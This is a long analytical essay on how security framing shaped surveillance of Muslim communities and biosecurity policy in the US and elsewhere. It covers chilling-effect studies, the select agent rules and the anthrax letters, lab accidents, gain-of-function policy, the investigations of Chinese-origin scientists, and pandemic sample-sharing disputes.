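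Critics say the Prevent duty teaches public servants to suspect Muslims. In 2015–16, about 65 percent of referrals concerned Islamist extremism. By 2024–25, when referrals reached a record 8,778, that share had fallen to about 10 percent. Extreme right-wing views accounted for 21 percent, and in more than half of the cases staff had identified no ideology. The government compares Prevent to protecting children from abuse. It points out that Channel is voluntary and says the programme has turned thousands of people away from extremism, but it has no comparison group to show how many of them would otherwise have become violent. The programme also misses people, including the teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. Staff had referred him three times, and officials closed his case each time.

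### People who change what they read and say

Surveillance can also affect people whom no officer contacts. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful reading, speech or meetings because they fear the consequences if somebody is watching. It is hard to measure because researchers have to detect what people did not do. The Snowden leaks of June 2013 gave researchers an unusual chance to measure it, because millions of people learned about the surveillance at nearly the same time.

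Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He chose them from a list of terrorism-related keywords that DHS used to monitor social media. He then compared monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 using an interrupted time series, which fits a trend before an event and tests whether it breaks afterwards. In simplified form:

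views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" and the number of months since June 2013 are both 0 before the leaks, and "after" is 1 from then on. The number *b* is the trend before the leaks, *c* is the sudden jump or drop, and *d* is the change in the trend. Penney found a sudden drop of roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar break.

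This method can show that readership changed in June 2013 by more than the earlier trend would predict, but it cannot by itself rule out other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent extra readers to articles on terrorism, which would make the later fall look larger. Comparing the terrorism articles with articles on infrastructure does little to solve this, because the bombing would not have raised interest in infrastructure as much. The page counts also left out most mobile readers, whose numbers were growing, so part of the later decline may be readers switching to mobile devices. The totals do not show whether the missing readers were students, journalists or people planning a crime.

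Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker made a better comparison in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate how likely each of 282 Google search terms was to get someone into trouble with, for example, the government or a friend. They then compared searches for sensitive terms with searches for other terms before and after the leaks, so a general change in Google use would affect both groups. In a 2014 version covering the United States and ten other countries, searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 2.2 points on Google's 100-point index. A later version with 41 countries found that people outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive subjects. The effect was much smaller than Penney's, which suggests that his figure may partly reflect other causes, though his articles were also more closely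 tied to terrorism.

An experiment can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of news events. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) randomly reminded some of 255 participants that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed them a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made participants less willing to express their opinion if they thought surveillance was justified and believed their opinion was unpopular. However, the study measured what people said they would do immediately after the reminder, which they may soon have forgotten.

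Evidence on lasting effects comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties in different districts, where the secret police had recruited different numbers of informers. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers less, voted less and earned less. East Germans could lose a career or go to prison over an informer's report, so these results apply better to surveillance in Xinjiang than to the NSA's collection of phone records.

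### Did people stop helping the police?

Exclusion can directly damage safety if people stop giving information to the police who watch them. In 2011 the sociologist Charles Kurzman reported that he could trace the source of the first information in 120 terrorism cases involving Muslim Americans, and that in 48 of them it was a tip from Muslim Americans. The FBI in New Jersey said that the New York police operations there had damaged its partnerships with Muslims and put national security at risk. A witness told the 9/11 Commission that NSEERS may also have made immigrants less willing to help. But officials disagreed about whether a related programme of interviews had built ties or caused hostility, and the tips Kurzman counted came in during the years when both NSEERS and the Demographics Unit were operating.

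Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq (2010) interviewed 300 Muslims in New York by telephone in 2009. People who thought the police made and applied counter-terrorism policy fairly were more willing to work with them and report suspicious activity. Fair policing may therefore encourage cooperation, but people who already trusted the police may also have judged their methods more favourably, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations. It also measured only what people said they would do.

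Tom Wong and colleagues tested the link in a survey experiment with 594 undocumented Mexican immigrants in San Diego. When told that local police were working with immigration officers, 61 percent said they would be less likely to report a crime they had witnessed, and 43 percent said they would be less likely to report one committed against them. Deportation is a stronger threat than an officer listening in a café, so the result applies better to NSEERS, which led to thousands of deportation cases, than to the Demographics Unit. Comparing the number of tips before and after August 2011, when New Yorkers learned of the unit, would be a more direct test, but the police hold those records and do not appear to have published such a count.

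## Did treating pathogens as weapons make biology safer?

Biologists first treated the dangers of genetic engineering as a question of laboratory safety. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA). Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect the people working with it and spread. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues worldwide to stop the most worrying experiments until scientists could meet to discuss them.

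About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. Participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest work needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, special ventilation and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines for the laboratories it supported.

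This was risk logic in Corry's sense, since the scientists had no enemy in mind and could loosen the rules as they learned more. The feared infections did not appear, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s. It is unclear how much the precautions helped, since most of the early experiments turned out to be less dangerous than people had thought.

Asilomar was not very inclusive, though. Apart from a few lawyers and some journalists, nearly everyone there was a scientist. Laboratory technicians and cleaners, who would be the first to catch anything, were not represented, nor were people living near the laboratories. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, objected to this in an open letter to the conference. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. Critics have argued ever since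 that calling the problem technical was enough to exclude the public, even without secrecy or security clearances.

Other people could have taken part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. A panel of residents from outside the field heard both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

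Leaving out weapons also had a drawback, because containment rules protect against careless researchers but not against a government that intends harm. When Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, their government was setting up a large secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

### The anthrax letters and the select agent rules

Until the 1990s, American law did little to control who could obtain human pathogens. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). The supplier's staff became suspicious when he rang to complain about the delay, and police found the vials unopened in his car. Because no law prohibited him from possessing the bacteria, he pleaded guilty to wire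 fraud.

Morse, an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), helped lead the committee that designed the response. Under a 1996 law, the government drew up a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, called select agents. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC before sending or receiving them, but a laboratory could keep anthrax it already had without registering.

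In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and two senators' offices. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, and the National Academies cite an estimate of more than $1 billion in direct economic damage. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the CDC could provide only a list that was probably incomplete. Officials and commentators warned that another biological attack was inevitable, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

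Congress accepted that view and passed two laws, in October 2001 and June 2002. Laboratories had to register any select agent they possessed, keep inventories, secure their stocks and admit inspectors. Everyone with access had to give fingerprints for a background check, and the law barred several categories of people, including most citizens of countries the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism. By the end of 2012 the programme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people. Much of this resembles the way governments license explosives or medicines, but excluding people by nationality is an extraordinary measure.

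Research funding also increased. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* puts the bioterrorism research budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases at $270 million in 2002, and Congress authorised at least $1.5 billion for 2003. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the number of laboratories built for dangerous airborne microbes and registered to handle select agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, and that no federal agency knew how many such laboratories the country had in total.

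In August 2008 the FBI announced that the spores in the letters had come from a flask at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. It blamed Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there. Ivins had killed himself the month before, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's account, but concluded that science alone could not show where the spores came from.

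If the FBI was right, Ivins, who worked in the biodefence programme, carried out the only deadly biological attack of the period. He kept working with anthrax until 2007 despite the new background checks. The expansion also gave thousands more people the training and access he had. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) records concern that the additional laboratories were raising the risk of accidents and giving insiders and outsiders more targets.

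### Have the rules prevented attacks?

No biological attack is known to have killed anyone in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001. This is weak evidence that the rules worked, because deadly attacks were also rare before them, and 25 years without one could easily be luck.

Biological weapons are also hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody. Two years later, its members killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. Would-be attackers may have preferred guns and bombs for reasons unrelated to laboratory registration.

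The best argument for the rules is that they would make it much harder for someone like Harris to get plague from a supplier. He would now need a registered laboratory, and having the bacteria without a peaceful purpose would itself be a crime. Investigators would also have a better list of laboratories to start from. However, many select agents occur in nature, and Morse notes that scientists doubt whether the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from collecting them there.

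Inventories are less useful for bacteria than for uranium. Regulators can weigh uranium to check for losses, but bacteria multiply, so a count of vials may look right even after a theft. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who advised the government on biosecurity, said counting creates a "false sense of security", according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity rules under review*. In June 2009 the Fort Detrick laboratory announced that it had found 9,220 samples not listed in its records, some of them decades old.

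CDC staff who reviewed incident reports from 2004 to 2010 found 11 laboratory-acquired infections and no confirmed thefts. Physical security may have prevented thefts. Accidents were still the more frequent cause of harm, although one successful attack could do more damage than many accidents.

### What happened to research

Security rules could also make people less safe by slowing work on vaccines and treatments. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for such damage in published research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted papers, authors, newcomers and joint publications before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

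The field as a whole grew as more papers came out, new researchers joined, and more institutions worked together. A few gatekeeper institutions did not take over, although Dias and colleagues had expected them to. However, authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

The biggest change was a fall in papers published per dollar of funding. Anthrax researchers published 17 papers per $1 million before 2002 and three afterwards, as Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola, the figure fell from 14 to six, according to Scientific American's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Researchers said that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took, and that grant money was going to guards, cameras and walls.

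These figures cannot show how much of the fall the rules caused, because funding rose sharply at the same time. A field that went from $1 million and 17 papers to $10 million and 30 papers would show the same drop while publishing nearly twice as much. Papers per dollar could fall as funding grows because new laboratories take years to build and staff, and the best projects may already have been funded. The earlier figure also amounts to only $59,000 a paper, which suggests that other budgets paid for some of the work. *Klebsiella* is a weak comparison because its funding did not rise as sharply. Counting papers also gives a minor finding the same weight as a new vaccine.

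The results on foreign collaboration are mixed too. Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, told Grant that the laws had inhibited joint work between American and foreign scientists. But in the published results, such work increased for Ebola and fell only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules applied least directly to that research, so they may not have caused the fall.

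Individual researchers described clearer delays. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at Fort Detrick, needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. A decade later, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even a lower-security one, partly because of the army's additional rules. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan.

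A diagnostic laboratory that identifies a select agent has a week to transfer or destroy it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that many laboratories destroy their samples because a mistake in the paperwork could bring fines or even prison. Researchers then lose material they could have used to track a disease or test a drug.

Biodefence funding also paid for products that few companies would have developed. After 2001 the US government funded a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack. No attack came, but in 2022 health services used the vaccine against an international outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox. This is probably the clearest health benefit of treating pathogens as a security threat, although it came from the spending and not from restrictions on access. In 2005, however, more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the spending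 was drawing scientists away from diseases that mattered more to public health.

### Accidents behind the locked doors

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta that prepared for bioterrorism sent anthrax samples to less protected laboratories without making sure the bacteria were dead. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In July a scientist at the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room. Only two laboratories in the world, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, had permission to keep it.

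Later that month the CDC disclosed that its influenza laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu virus with a dangerous one and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, where scientists noticed the problem when their chickens died. The influenza laboratory heard about the mistake in May, but the CDC's leaders did not find out for about six weeks. In 2015 the army discovered that a laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that was supposed to be dead for more than a decade, and samples had reached all 50 states.

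Background checks and guards could not have prevented these accidents, because authorised staff made the mistakes. The CDC's own investigators mainly blamed the anthrax incident on the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. Some of these laboratories belonged to the agencies that enforced the select agent rules, a conflict of interest much like the Atomic Energy Commission's. In 2017 the GAO reported that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it inspected. Experts told the GAO that counting vials and checking inventory records left inspectors less time for other parts of safety and security.

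Harsh penalties can discourage people from reporting accidents, even though the select agent rules require it. Greenberger's Senate testimony lists a case at Texas A&M University involving *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long fever. The university did not report a worker's infection in 2006, and the infection became public the next year only because the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, used a state public records law. The CDC then suspended the university's select agent research, and the university later paid $1 million.

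The United States still has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. The select agent programme is a partial exception, but it covers only the microbes and toxins on its list. For most other microbes, the rules depend on who pays for the research.

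### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, each altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The original virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and the journals published both in full.

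Supporters say these experiments, often called gain-of-function research, can show which natural strains to watch and help design vaccines. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other critics think the benefit is too small to justify the chance of an accidental pandemic. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put that chance at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for each year a laboratory does such work. Fouchier replied that an infection should spread from a laboratory like his less than once in 33 billion years.

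After the accidents of 2014, the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS and hired consultants to assess the risks. The consultants could compare the risks of different experiments but could not estimate absolute risk, because no one had collected the necessary data. After more than a decade of heavy spending on biosecurity, officials still lacked basic figures on laboratory accidents.

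| Date | What changed | Who reviewed the research |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Extra checks on seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed agents | Funding agencies |
| October 2014 | Funding pause for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Agencies could grant exceptions |
| December 2017 | Funding possible again, after a special review | A health department panel |
| May 2024 | One wider policy, due to take effect in May 2025 | Research institutions and funding agencies |
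| May 2025 | Executive order suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funding agencies |
| July 2026 | Funding ban on seven kinds of research | One board for the whole government |

The 2017 panel worked in private. News came out in 2019 that it had cleared further bird flu work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the public could not see the panel's reasons. The pandemic then made the subject much more political, because scientists and intelligence agencies disagreed over whether COVID-19 had begun with a laboratory accident in Wuhan.

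President Trump signed his order on 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It also required officials to end funding for such work in "countries of concern", including China, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Forty projects stopped that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that they will stay suspended for now under the new policy.

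The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for, among other things, research likely to make a microbe more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, if the result could seriously damage society. A single board will review borderline proposals. It must name its members and publish a yearly report, which addresses some complaints about the 2017 panel. Taking reviews away from individual funders should also reduce conflicts of interest, although the funding agencies set up the board together.

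The policy replaces a list of microbes with what officials call a risk-based approach, but parts of it treat research as a security threat. It bars funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, so even a harmless study of crops there would be ineligible. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can contribute to the board's assessments. A scientist who fails to notice and report that a project has become dangerous may lose federal funding for up to five years.

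Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology would rather see money go to safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

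Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the new review system are in place. On that deadline, the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that stopping all American funders from supporting such research would still take an act of Congress.

The NIH is also rewriting the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), opened to public comment until 19 October, proposes to extend them from engineered DNA to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. Laboratories would have to report any infection caught at work and any release that could endanger the community. These rules would apply to researchers of any nationality, but only at institutions that take NIH money.

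## Who was shut out of science and medicine by biosecurity policy?

When Congress tightened the select agent rules after the anthrax letters, it created a class of "restricted persons" who may not handle the listed microbes and toxins. The definition in the U.S. Code includes people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, immigrants without legal status and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. It also includes citizens of countries listed as supporters of terrorism, unless they are U.S. permanent residents. In 2001 those countries were Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, also lists members of terrorist organisations and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. A restricted person who possesses a listed microbe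 faces up to ten years in prison, according to a report by the U.S. House of Representatives.

Most of these categories depend on a person's own history, but the nationality rule does not. An Iranian doctoral student with a clean record is as ineligible as someone convicted of a bombing. Officials can argue that they cannot check a record in Tehran and that a hostile government can put pressure on a student's relatives, but both points apply equally to several countries that are not on the list. Nobody knows how many scientists the rule has kept out, because laboratory employers who know the rule will not offer them the job.

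Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, officials also search criminal, immigration and national security databases for people an intelligence or police agency "reasonably" suspects of involvement in terrorism, even if they have never been charged.

### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler, chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical centre in Lubbock, had studied plague for decades and was not a restricted person. According to the Fifth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Butler* (2005), he cultured plague bacteria from patients in Tanzania in April 2002 and brought samples home. Three federal bodies, including the army, had reportedly encouraged his research. On 13 January 2003 he reported 30 vials missing. FBI agents arrived in Lubbock within hours, and Butler eventually told them he had destroyed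 the vials by accident.

The first indictment had 15 counts, nearly all about moving the bacteria or lying to the FBI. Four months later prosecutors added 54 counts about money. One drug company had been paying the university $2,400 for each patient in Butler's studies, and paying Butler another $2,400 under separate contracts that the university apparently did not know about.

The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI and of smuggling plague into the country. It convicted him on 44 counts over the contracts and three over plague, including illegally sending bacteria to Tanzania and making a false statement on the waybill. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, cutting seven years from a possible nine (Malakoff, 2004, *Butler Gambles on Appeal*).

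Butler would have had to answer for the money even if he had not reported the vials missing, because the university had learned of the contracts six months before the plague scare and its auditors had written to him four days before his report. It is much less clear that federal prosecutors would have taken an interest in a professor's consulting fees if the FBI had not first come looking for stolen plague. The many scientists who thought the government had punished a colleague for making a report were therefore only partly right. Butler gave up his medical licence, according to a timeline kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Miller's *Thomas Butler loses appeal* reports that by the time he lost his appeal in October 2005, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences was discussing how to help him find work. The case gave others who found samples missing a reason not to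 report it.

### Investigations of scientists with ties to China

China was not on the terrorism list, so the restricted persons rule did not exclude Chinese scientists, but they still came under suspicion. In August 2018 Francis Collins, director of the NIH, wrote to American universities asking them to look into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. That autumn the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage. The initiative covered every field of technology, while the NIH inquiries focused on biology and medicine.

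*MIT Technology Review* counted 148 people charged in 77 China Initiative cases by December 2021, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. The Chinese share of defendants had begun rising before the initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, which used names to infer whether defendants were Chinese, put their share of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act at 17 percent from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. The increase could reflect more theft on behalf of China, more suspicion of Chinese people, or both.

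Some of the alleged theft was real. Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing the hospital's research on exosomes, tiny particles that cells release. They had set up a company in China to profit from it. In December 2019 customs officers in Boston found 21 vials of biological material in the luggage of Zaosong Zheng, a cancer researcher on his way to China. He later pleaded guilty to lying to the officers. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet engine technology.

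About two dozen academics faced charges, usually for failing to tell a funding agency about a post or a grant in China. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China. The Ohio case makes that too sweeping for the initiative as a whole, but it fits the professors reasonably well. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022.

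The NIH inquiries affected more scientists and are continuing. Applicants for NIH money must list their other posts and funding, so the agency can check whether someone else already funds the same work. *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026) counts allegations against 721 scientists since 2017. The NIH contacted universities about 273 of them, and China was the country of concern in 243 of those cases. The agency records race but not national origin, so the closest available figure for Chinese origin is the number who described themselves as Asian, which was 202 of the 273, or 74 percent.

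| Outcome by 12 June 2026 | Cases | Share of 273 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one serious disclosure violation | 236 | 86% |
| No violation found | 10 | 4% |
| Scientist resigned or lost the job | 122 | 45% |
| University kept the scientist but barred them from NIH grants | 57 | 21% |
| Scientist removed from reviewing others' applications | 214 | 78% |
| Criminal conviction | 3 | 1% |

The NIH can fairly say that most of these people broke a rule, and the government recovered, or reached agreements to recover, nearly $40 million. But a "serious violation" here means failing to disclose a grant, award, patent or financial interest, which is not theft. About 40 scientists left their jobs for every one convicted, without the protections of a trial. One of the three convicted, Charles Lieber of Harvard, was not of Chinese origin.

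GAO's *Research Security* (2026), an audit of five funding agencies, looked for discrimination in the NIH's figures. The likelihood of investigation differed by race even after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. The share of cases with a serious violation did not differ significantly by race, which GAO took as a sign that outcomes were even-handed. If officials had been opening cases against Asian scientists on weak evidence, fewer of those cases should have turned up a serious violation. But the comparison includes only people who had attracted suspicion. A scientist with an undeclared post in Germany would not appear in the data if nobody had checked.

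None of the five agencies had checked whether its safeguards against discrimination worked, and the Department of Energy disagreed that it needed to. Accused scientists also depend heavily on their universities to respond on their behalf, and people GAO interviewed said a university may care more about its relationship with the agency than about the scientist. However, university officials told GAO that common disclosure forms had made the requirements clearer and less burdensome.

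### What the inquiries did to research

Ruixue Jia and three co-authors measured the effect on American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China. In Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, the comparison group is scientists who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations fell in both groups after 2018, because newer papers have had less time to collect them, so what matters is the difference between the two falls. In logarithms, where small differences can be read roughly as percentages, it was

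(−0.96) − (−0.87) = −0.09

or about 9 percent. After adjusting for earlier productivity and ethnicity, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10 percent. The number of papers in PubMed, the main medical index, fell by only 2 percent. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China. Scientists of Asian heritage lost more than others. Fewer citations need not mean worse science, though, since people tend to cite their collaborators and some of these scientists had stopped collaborating.

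The best-known evidence on fear is a survey by Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* and published in *PNAS* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. The most quoted figure is that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, but this does not show that they planned to leave, and 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

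There was no list of all such scientists from which to draw a random sample, so the survey's response rate is unknown. Frightened people may also have been more likely to answer. The researchers ran the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest. Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably overstates the harm, because of how respondents were selected and because they may have wanted to give the expected answers. Respondents also had fears beyond the initiative. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent chose government investigations and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hatred and violence.

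Departures are better evidence than intentions to leave. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published paper, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose 75 percent after the initiative began. If that rise runs from 2018 to 2021, departures grew by roughly 7 percent a year before the initiative and 20 percent a year after it. China was also offering more money and better laboratories, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans, so the initiative cannot account for all of the increase. Those who left were still a very small part of the Chinese-American scientific workforce.

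In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, as *Pandora's Box* reports. Some scientists thought her statement did not go far enough.

### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Whole countries can also lose out. Since the 1950s, laboratories around the world had sent influenza samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). A few large centres in rich countries studied the samples and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies, which sold most of their vaccine to governments that could pay in advance. By early 2007, bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesian officials learned that an Australian company had made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking them, and they expected that Indonesia couldn't afford such a vaccine in a pandemic.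 The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to the network.

Supari's decision to withhold virus samples was dangerous. Without them, scientists abroad could not easily tell whether the virus was changing or whether their trial vaccines still matched it. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if it had begun to spread between people. Supari also suggested that the United States might use the samples to make weapons. She had no good evidence for this, but the genetic data was kept in a restricted database at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which made the suspicion easier to believe.

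Stefan Elbe, a political scientist at the University of Sussex, argued in *Haggling over Viruses* (2010) that treating bird flu as a security threat helped cause the dispute over Indonesia's virus samples. Rich governments rushed to stockpile drugs and vaccines, which left less for everyone else. Their alarm also made the samples more valuable, which gave Indonesia bargaining power. Its complaint about unequal access would have been just as valid without the alarm, but it might have attracted less attention.

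The complaint proved justified in 2009, when a different influenza virus caused a pandemic. Rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine, and donated doses reached many poorer countries late. In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine company that wants virus samples from the network must now sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10 percent of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also together pay half of its running costs. There has been no influenza pandemic since, so those contracts are untested. The framework does not cover other diseases, including COVID-19. By the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of COVID-19 vaccine.

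The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential. During a pandemic emergency, participating companies would make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. Countries left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and they cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. On 1 May 2026 the WHO (2026) announced that negotiators needed more time, and PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, reports that the World Health Assembly agreed later that month to give it to them.

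The annex was still unfinished in November. The South Centre, a Geneva think tank of developing countries, asked in its *SC Statement to IGWG 9* (2026) for common rules under which countries would share samples and genetic sequences mainly through the new system, with "rapid access and benefit sharing on an equal footing". This is close to what Indonesia wanted in 2007. Drug companies and several rich countries worry that conditions on genetic data would slow vaccine research in its first weeks, when speed matters most. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, is not taking part.

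### AIDS at the Security Council

The response to AIDS is the best evidence that treating a disease as a security threat can bring people into medicine instead of shutting them out. In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated the epidemic in Africa, the first time it had devoted a meeting to a disease. Speakers warned that AIDS could weaken armies and bring down governments. Hardly anyone in Africa was receiving treatment at the time. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002, and in 2003 President Bush announced a $15 billion programme, PEPFAR, which the US government credits with saving about 25 million lives. Even if that figure is several times too high, few security measures have done as much good.

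In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), written after funding had begun to arrive, Elbe considered the case for treating the epidemic as a security threat. He accepted that security language could raise awareness and money, but warned that it might shift responsibility from health workers and patients' groups to soldiers and intelligence services, who could override the rights of people living with HIV. Governments might also judge the epidemic by its effect on their own security, and so treat soldiers and officials first and lose interest in countries of little strategic importance to them. Calling the disease an overwhelming threat would also undo the work of activists who had spent years persuading people not to fear those who had it. Elbe thought the dilemma had no clean solution.

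The worst of this did not happen on a large scale. PEPFAR paid mostly for clinics and drugs for ordinary patients. The United States barred most foreigners with HIV from entering until 2010, but that ban dated from 1987, so the Security Council debate cannot have caused it.

It is harder to say how much of the money came from the security argument. Treatment became affordable at almost the same time, when the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of drugs for about $350 in 2001. The usual price had been over $10,000. South African activists were fighting drug companies over patents, and American evangelicals were lobbying the White House. Bush introduced PEPFAR as "a work of mercy".

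PEPFAR's choice of countries offers a rough test of the role of security concerns. In September 2002 American intelligence analysts named Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China as the large countries where a growing AIDS epidemic mattered most for security. Only Nigeria and Ethiopia were among PEPFAR's 15 focus countries, which were mostly African states with severe epidemics. International funding for malaria also rose more than tenfold between 2000 and 2010, although no comparable campaign presented it as a security threat. But malaria benefited from the Global Fund, which was created largely because of AIDS.

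The security argument probably helped persuade some ministers and members of Congress who would not have responded to an appeal for charity, but the evidence does not show that it accounted for most of the money. The argument was also weaker than it sounded in 2000. In a 2005 report for UNAIDS, Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins found that many widely repeated infection rates for African armies had little evidence behind them. The predicted wave of collapsing states also never came.

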